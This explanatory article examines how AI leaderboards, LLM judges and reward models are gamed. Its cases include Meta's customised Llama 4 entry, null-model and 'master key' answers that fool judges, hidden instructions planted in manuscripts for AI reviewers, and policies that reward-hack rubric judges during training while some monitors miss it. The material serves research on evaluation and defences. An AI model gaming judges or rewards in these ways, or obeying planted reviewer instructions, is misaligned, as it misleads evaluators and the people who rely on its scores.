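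The main advantage of the observational cases is that people had more time to respond. A participant in Kenya had about six days to respond to an offer worth a few dollars, while Colombian officials had years to respond and elections to win. A person can make more calls in six days, but with more time and a larger prize, someone might write software to send the texts or sell the service to others, and the measured costs would then be out of date.

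## How informed outsiders game AI leaderboards and automated judges

A high place on a public leaderboard wins an AI company attention from the press and potential customers. The company can also build many versions of a model and compare their scores, which lets it respond to a scoring rule on a scale that no participant in the Kenyan experiment could match.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators (known at various times as LMSYS, LMArena and Arena) fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, much as developers do when they train a reward model. The main difference is that the Arena gives each model one score for all its answers. On its scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their matchups.

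In spring 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which did much better than the version it released. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They also published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when the operators added it, according to an 11 April post quoted in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (Techedt).

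Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but had not explained that the results did not apply to the freely available model. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account may not be first-hand.

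It is unclear how much of the experimental version's higher score was gaming, since some people may really prefer a chattier model. The clearest harm was to people who chose the released model because of the experimental version's score.

### Picking the best of many private entries

Meta also tested many unreleased models on Arena under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million Arena battles and found 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. A company could see how each variant scored, release one and leave the other scores unpublished.

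This would help even a company that knew nothing about voters' tastes. If it enters several identical copies of a model, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will usually be too high, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the AI company Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers disclose that several of them, including the first author, worked for Cohere, which competes in the Arena.

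Arena's operators objected in a published reply that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the error.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on the spread of the simulated scores, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

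A rough calculation suggests a benefit closer to Arena's figure. The identical copies had margins of error of about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, a typical chance error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points too high on average. The error shrinks with more votes, and Arena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 entries implies a typical error of about 5 points. A benefit of 11 to 21 points raises a model's apparent win rate against an equal opponent by only two or three percentage points, but it can move the model above several close competitors.

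New votes remove the chance error and leave the real differences between variants. Arena considers testing variants a service to companies, because a good benchmark should help them find their best model. But "best" here means the model that Arena voters like most, and a company that tests 27 variants can learn a lot about voters' tastes, including tastes that have little to do with quality. Willison complained that Arena did not address the incentive it was giving companies to submit dozens of models and publish only the highest score.

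Companies also receive conversations from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received about 30%. This data helps companies prepare models for the Arena, partly because some prompts recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025.

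To estimate the value of the data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively, with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed between 64.4% and 66.5%.

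Singh and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. Arena replied that an LLM judge, not human voters, had decided the ArenaHard comparisons. MMLU is also a weak reference score here, because a model can learn to write much more useful answers without learning more facts. The experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps a great deal with Arena-style prompts, but not how much of the gain was gaming.

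The two sides also dispute who knew about private testing. Arena says it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could use them. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew they could test several models at once.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company's private variants, for example to three. LMArena (2025) instead confirmed that all companies may test several variants and receive the results privately. It now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. This reduces the advantage from lucky scores, but companies can still use private tests to learn what voters like.

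### Correcting for length and style

The operators had released a correction for some of those tastes in August 2024, with LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γz))), where z = (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

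Here β is a model's score, L is the length of its answer, and γ is the effect of length, which the operators estimate from the votes. The division makes a 20-word difference matter more between short answers. For example, z is 0.02 for lengths of 520 and 500, but 0.33 for 40 and 20. If γ were 1.2, a model with answers twice as long as an equally good rival's would win 60% of the votes. The correction attributes the extra wins to length and leaves the two models with equal scores.

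The operators added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, and found that length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

These shifts do not prove that the models that fell had gamed the votes. Li and colleagues caution that long answers may be better, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. The correction may then remove credit for useful explanation as well as for padding. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the two by showing voters the same content at different lengths.

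The correction also covers only the features that somebody thought to include. Its first version left out emojis and tone, which LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects on search answers than on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the operators left the correction off the search leaderboard while they studied it. In May 2026, they began to count votes from a new kind of battle that interrupts an ordinary conversation, and they found two more biases and added a term for each. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

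### Which formats judges favour

Human votes are slow and expensive, so many leaderboards use an LLM judge. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly such judges and several reward models react to formatting. They collected answers that contained a feature such as bold text, paired each with a copy in which only that feature was removed, and recorded how often a judge preferred the formatted version, counting ties as half a win. They used 200 pairs for each feature. A judge that ignored formatting would score about 50%.

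| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork-Critic | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 99.25% | 95.5% | 98% |
| Lists | 75.75% | 88.75% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.75% | 97.25% | 15% | 55% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 77.75% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Links | 87.25% | 75% | 64.5% | 27% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.75% | 85% | 59.5% | 28.5% |

Adding emojis to an answer helps with GPT-4 Turbo but usually hurts with FsfairX, so knowing one judge's preferences can mislead someone facing another. Bold text is a safer choice because all four judges strongly favoured it. Some preference for formatting is reasonable, since a list can make instructions easier to follow and a link can support a claim. Preferring the same answer 80% of the time because it has exclamation marks is much harder to justify.

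People share some of these preferences. In a set of about 50,000 Arena votes, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reacts to most of these features more strongly than people do, and that people, unlike GPT-4, do not favor emojis and links. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the matched pairs, because the longer answers may also have had better content.

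Judges can also reward polish and overlook serious faults. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave human and AI judges deliberately flawed answers. The judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well developers had trained their models to behave as intended.

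An outsider who supplies a small part of a developer's preference data may be able to give the reward model a new preference that no other outsider knows about. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples of bold text from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred bold text in 57.5% of matched pairs. They then added pairs in which the better-rated answer had bold text and the other did not. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or about one pair in 140, the preference rose to 88%. For lists, one pair in 700 raised the preference from 51% to 71.5%.

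Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that formatting helps models on leaderboards. They ranked eight models with an ordinary reward model and again with one that they had corrected for bold text and lists. All four models based on Llama fell in the second ranking. Llama-3-70B dropped from second to fifth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. But both reward models were also based on Llama and may have been biased toward related models, so the corrected ranking is not necessarily the true order of quality.

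Their correction trains the reward model to produce two scores, one that tracks the amount of formatting and one that is as unrelated to it as possible. Together, the scores are trained to predict people's choices, and the developer then discards the formatting score. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while the model's accuracy on other comparisons stayed about the same or improved. Deleting every pair that contained these formats removed 57% of the data, and a model trained on the rest was less accurate.

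### Winning without an answer

It is hard to tell whether a well-formatted answer wins by gaming the judge or by being better. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) avoids this problem by testing a "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text to every prompt, so any win must come from gaming. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the null model beat the comparison answers 86.5% of the time after an adjustment for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, the automated benchmark that Singh and colleagues used, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. All three results were among the best on those benchmarks at the time.

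Singh and colleagues defended their use of ArenaHard partly by citing its 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings. That correlation came from models that tried to answer the questions, and the null model shows that ArenaHard scores can completely fail to predict human rankings for an entrant that doesn't try.

The null model gives the same answer to every prompt, so anyone who reads a few of its answers will easily catch it. The researchers describe their experiments mainly as a proof of concept, but warn that an attacker could use a language model to write less obvious cheating text. They released their code and called for defences against cheating.

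*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* concerns judges that compare two open-ended answers or grade one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges that check an answer against a known solution can be fooled too, though they should be harder to fool. These judges rewarded nearly empty answers, such as a single symbol or a stock phrase for introducing a solution. The researchers call these answers "master keys" because they worked on many judges and questions.

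Unlike the null model's text, which an attacker has to craft, a master key can be produced by chance by a model in training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, describes a policy that discovered master keys during training and ended up writing little else. The survey also covers attacks in which a program searches for text that will sway a judge. In another attack, a model is made to put emojis in its harmful answers. The emojis disrupt how a moderation model splits the text into pieces, which makes the harm harder to detect.

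The researchers who found the master keys also published a fix. They added generic opening lines to a judge's training data and trained new versions of two models from the Qwen family. These were more robust, though they might still reward a different kind of empty answer. The researchers also recommended using medium-sized models as judges, leaving the question out of the judge's prompt where possible, and being cautious about asking judges to reason step by step. Developers who cannot retrain their judge could still change its prompt.

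### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in scientific manuscripts. Some peer reviewers paste submissions into a chatbot, which then receives instructions that a human reader would not see. This is the same trick as hiding keywords on a web page, except that the author can write an order in plain language.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. It sorts the instructions into four types, from short commands to write a positive review to detailed frameworks for evaluating the manuscript. Whoever hid the instructions only had to guess that a reviewer might use a chatbot and that the chatbot might obey text in the manuscript. They did not need to know a particular model's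 preferences.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects the possible defence that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors' own papers. An author who wanted only to detect AI use could have instructed the AI to include a harmless, unusual word in the review. The paper allows that motives probably varied, and some authors may have copied an instruction without much thought.

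The 18 manuscripts are evidence of attempts, but they do not show how many reviewers used a chatbot or how many reviews changed. They may also be a small share of all attempts, since an author could include an instruction in the version sent for review and remove it before publication.

Elsevier prohibits reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it. A ban protects a paper's evaluation only if reviewers comply, and a reviewer who secretly breaks it is unlikely to check for hidden text. Where AI use is allowed, the publisher could remove invisible text before review. That would stop hidden commands but leave visible text written to get a favorable review from the model.

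### Critics that invent faults

Developers can train a critic model to catch such tricks by looking for faults. But they also score the critic, so it can game its own reward by reporting faults that do not exist.

If a critic earns one point for each real fault it reports and loses nothing for a false report, it gains on average by reporting anything with even a 1% chance of being a real fault. If it loses half a point for each false report, it gains on average only from reports with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Setting the penalty is difficult because someone must decide which reports are false, and a convincing false report takes time to check.

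*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a way to evaluate critiques of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then ranked critiques of the altered code, so they knew of at least one real bug in it. They also recorded whether a critique contained invented bugs or "nitpicks", and had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise.

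Longer critiques were more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks, so rewarding a critic for thoroughness could push it towards false reports unless the contractors notice them and mark the critique down. This does not prove that training caused the inventions, because an untrained critic that writes more also has more chances to be wrong. A direct test would count the same critic's false reports before and after training, in critiques of the same length.

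A critic that was never trained for the role can also invent faults. *CriticAL* (2024) compares two ways of using a language model to criticise statistical models. In one example, the statistical model lacked a relevant variable, the floor of a building. An ordinary critic reported nonexistent problems and led to the addition of irrelevant variables such as county and soil. CriticAL instead has to express each suspected fault as a summary statistic, a number that can reveal a mismatch between the model and the data. It made fewer changes, and they addressed the missing variable. The researchers measured its rates of true and false reports on problems where they had created the faults themselves.

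This works because a program can compare a statistical model's predictions with data, but it has no equivalent check for a complaint that an essay is unconvincing. Even simple checks can produce false reports. The rules behind Arena's score for how well AI agents use a computer's command line sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, and in October 2026 Arena replaced them with an LLM judge that considers the purpose of each command. Arena says the new assessment is more accurate, but the judge is another learned signal that model developers could come to target.

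### Whether repair or exploitation comes first

In several of these cases, someone was exploiting the fault before anyone published it. Authors were hiding instructions in their manuscripts before Nikkei Asia exposed the practice, and companies were privately testing many variants before Singh and colleagues reported the advantage this gave them. That report led Arena to make a partial repair, the preliminary label, less than five months later. The master keys may be another case, since the account of the policy's training suggests that it found them before the researchers announced them.

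Arena published its correction for length and formatting, along with the code, more than seven months before the best-known case of customisation, the controversy over Meta's experimental model. Meta could have learned from the publication which features voters reward, but it could also have learned this from its own private tests. The correction also let readers discount the length and formatting of a model's answers, though at first not their emojis.

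Publication of the null model gave attackers a working method before defenders had a general fix. The proof of concept did not depend on anyone having already used the method. Its most obvious form is easy to spot, so the danger lies in disguised versions, which a leaderboard's operators might never detect. Known cases therefore cannot establish that exploitation usually comes before publication. Researchers often investigate practices that have already raised suspicion, and a company that learns a trick from a paper has good reason to keep quiet about using it.

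How quickly a fix takes effect depends partly on who controls the scores. Arena keeps its past votes, so it can correct every model's score at once, including those of models that benefited years ago. In September 2026, it changed a score that had credited models for fixing mistakes after users corrected them. Models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, while a model that was right the first time earned none. Arena announced the fault and the new method together. A better LLM judge spreads more slowly because every developer who uses the old one has to replace it. Until they do, anyone who knows which judge they face can still use the published fault.

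## Training runs in which the model is not told the criteria

Pang and colleagues trained a Sudoku policy that learned to exploit a flaw in its reward, although nobody had described the reward to it. Anyone who claims that telling a model the criteria makes gaming worse needs to compare against runs like this one, in which the policy sees only a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score. Researchers have measured how much gaming such runs produce and have begun to explain when it starts.

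### Over-optimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, reported the first systematic measurements of how quality changes as a policy is optimised harder for a high reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model, whose score is correct by definition in this artificial setting.

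They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the policy itself never changes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step. In both cases the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

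KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10. With d as the square root of the KL, the gold score R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

A score of zero is the starting policy's average. α sets how strongly optimisation raises the gold score, and β sets how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain disappears at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy, because each update builds on the previous one. Its gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

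Gao and colleagues relate the two terms to variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the regressional variant, which is due to noise. Simple noise cannot make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall, and most of β, to the extremal variant, in which the policy's answers become unlike any in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and began to fall later.

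The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

They also found that a penalty for diverging from the starting policy did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from it. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

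The formulas left out the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues saw that more data helped, and that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance, but they found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

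√min(ln M, K)

A policy can benefit from moving further from its starting point until K reaches about ln M. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to guide it, and more optimisation risks making the answers worse. Under this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 12%.

Aouad and colleagues derived the rule for an idealised case in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. They then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. These experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the starting policy's answers, so they are less direct evidence about reinforcement learning. They also note that other researchers have found the rise and fall in policies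 trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Counting false credits

A gold score can show that the policy has stopped improving, but not what it is doing instead. A rubric lets researchers check each criterion for which the judge gave credit. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. Only the judge saw the rubrics. Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the update favoured those that scored above the group's average. The four main runs differed only in subject and in the judge, which was either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

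Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and found the rubric items that the judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then had the three-model reference panel check these new credits and calculated the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the judge newly credits items worth 5, 3 and 2 points. If all three panel models reject the 3-point item and only two reject the 2-point item, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The rule is deliberately cautious because an item is cleared if even one panel model agrees with the judge.

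| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The rate of false credits can rise while their number falls. If the policy first gains 100 points of new credit, 39 of them false, and later gains 40, 26 of them false, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even though there are fewer false credits. This can happen because the policy has run out of real improvements. The total scores help show whether a rising rate reflects more false credits or only fewer real improvements. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising steeply, but the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. With the strong judge, the two scores moved closely together.

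Larger policies had the same problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Panel scores were higher, but the exploitation rate also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier finding that over-optimisation depended little on policy size.

Training also did not change the kinds of error much. The three types of failure described earlier (partly met items, unstated content and loose matches) kept nearly the same shares throughout. The most common single fault, at 32.9% of cases, was that the judge credited an item that required two things when the answer contained only one. In another 21.1%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote the explanations used to sort the errors, so the categories are not an independent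 check on the panel. Still, the stable shares suggest that the policy wrote more of the vague, plausible material that the judge had credited too generously from the start, rather than finding an unusual way to exploit it.

### When the rubric is incomplete

The strong judge removed most of the false credits, but the panel's verdict on the trained policy still depended on the rubric, as mentioned earlier. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric and the original model's on 78.4% without it. The panel models also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

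| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the criteria for including something to 42.5%, while it did slightly worse on the criteria for avoiding something. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the number of incorrect claims rose with it. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train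 on rebalanced rubrics, so they describe this as a correlation, not a proven cause.

The judges without a rubric also had criteria. They were told to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training had produced. A panel of doctors might have objected less to the length.

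Whether the policy appears to improve depends on the reference score. The original model scored 0.214 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.316 by the end. But about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards answers for including something, so the benchmark partly shares the flaw. When the panel judged answers to HealthBench prompts without rubrics, it rated the trained policy slightly below the original model overall, at 4.41 against 4.64.

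Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that does not require an expensive panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it would write if it knew the criteria. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking around the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising until the end. A developer could therefore use this measure to decide when to stop training. It would not reveal an incomplete rubric, however, because the answers used for comparison are written to satisfy that same rubric.

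Even after training, the policy scored well below what the original medical model could score with the rubric in its prompt. Before any training, the panel gave that model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The best checkpoint trained with the weak judge got 0.38. Part of the gap arises because almost half of the rubrics' weight was on items that state a specific claim, such as why blood becomes diluted in pregnancy, so a model that reads the rubric gets many of the answers as well as the scoring rule.

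### Planting one preference at a time

GPT-4o-mini has many faults at once, and it is hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they know the fault because they put it there. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second judge checks for a single planted feature. The policy receives

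reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 and the feature gets 0.9, which beats a plain answer with a clean score of 0.8.

The researchers planted preferences for certain words, a warm closing tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. In one run, the second judge rewarded words related to "empower". They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with each preference on both HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks.

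They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the reward exceeded the clean score by a set margin and the feature appeared in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. Since these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of them and used the step that came up most often. The table gives that step, the range across all 12 combinations, and an odds ratio explained below.

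| Tasks | Planted preference | Onset step | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
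| VerInstruct | Warm tone | No hacking | | |
| HealthBench | Fixed layout | No hacking | | |

Wang and colleagues define a preference's discoverability as how easily a policy finds it, and measure discoverability by the onset. They explain these differences by whether the feature tended to occur in good answers before hacking began. The odds ratio is the feature's odds among successful answers divided by its odds among unsuccessful ones, over the first 60 steps. If 10% of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of successful ones do. Training that rewards good answers will then tend to discourage self-praise at first, despite the bonus. It has no such effect on a feature with a ratio near 1.

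Within each set of tasks, a lower ratio always went with a later onset. The pattern is less consistent across all six runs, since the preference for certain words on VerInstruct had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset. Six runs is also a small sample, and the ratio does not reflect how common a feature is. If a feature appears in one in a thousand successful answers and one in a thousand unsuccessful ones, the ratio is 1, but the policy will seldom produce it by chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that no hacking appeared in two of the eight settings because the features were rare. Warm closings are unusual in instruction-following tasks, as are rigid layouts in medical answers. They think longer training might have produced hacking there too.

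Exploitability, the other property they measure, is how fast a feature spreads after the onset. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed layout on VerInstruct spread much more slowly. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for the words, 98.7% for the tone and 95% for the self-praise, but only 66% for the layout. It is plausible that a policy cannot quickly exploit a feature it has trouble writing, but the evidence is a single slow case.

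The size of the bonus affected when the model discovered the rewarded feature more than how quickly the feature then spread through its answers. Raising the bonus for certain words on HealthBench from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. On VerInstruct, the share of answers with the rewarded layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

Hacking damaged some policies more than others. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a planted preference raised this to 47.4. Policies trained with the word and tone preferences still ended slightly above the original, at 44.4 and 43.2, so they improved and gamed the reward in the same run. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, all three hacking policies ended below the original model. Their scores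 on the general benchmark Arena-Hard sometimes hardly changed, possibly because its judge gives higher scores for some of the same features.

Wang and colleagues also used the runs to test whether an AI agent could tell when the hacking began from the training logs, without seeing the clean score. The best version was wrong by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents a run. Simpler monitors that read a fixed sample of answers missed the hacking altogether in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure the rate of false alarms.

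### Which flaw a policy finds first

The odds ratios come from runs in which the researchers did not vary how often the policy produced each trick. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, controlled this frequency. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. The tricks were 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept. They included the "master keys" described earlier, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:".

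Before training, they estimated the exposure of each trick, which is the number of times the policy can expect to be rewarded for it in one step:

exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

The runs had 256 answers per step. If 2% of answers use a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the trick's exposure, or expected number of accepted uses per step, is about 3.1. If 0.5% use another trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time, its exposure is about 1.2. The policy should therefore learn the first trick sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

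On its own, the policy produced any of these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and in control runs it had not begun to exploit the judge after 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it first on examples in which tricks replaced some of its own correct answers. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs.

Exploitation then began in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12. The researchers also planted just two tricks at a time, choosing pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors alone predicted different first tricks. Exposure predicted the first trick correctly in all six of these runs. But it predicts only the first trick, and in several runs the policy later switched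 to one that the judge accepted more often.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a judge resisted exploitation. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model it came from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the original model in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. A judge can therefore be better at grading ordinary answers but worse at grading the answers that training selects for. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge did reduce exploitation, but they had compared it with the panel on the policy's own answers to open questions, where it wrongly gave credit less often and made fewer errors overall.

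All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so a reward counts for more when few answers earn one. In a group of eight, a single accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, while each of six accepted answers gets about 0.5. If the policy can't yet solve a problem, an answer that uses a trick may be the only one rewarded in its group, whereas on a problem it can already solve, many honest answers are rewarded too. Developers train on hard problems because a policy has the most to learn from them, so they cannot easily avoid this risk.

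Exposure also helps explain the CHERRL results. In those runs, the second judge gives the bonus to nearly every answer with the planted feature, so exposure depends almost entirely on how often the policy writes that feature. This fits the suggestion that hacking did not occur in two settings because the feature was rare. The odds ratio may still matter, because a feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as the policy improves, which raises its exposure even without the bonus.

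### What the baseline leaves uncertain

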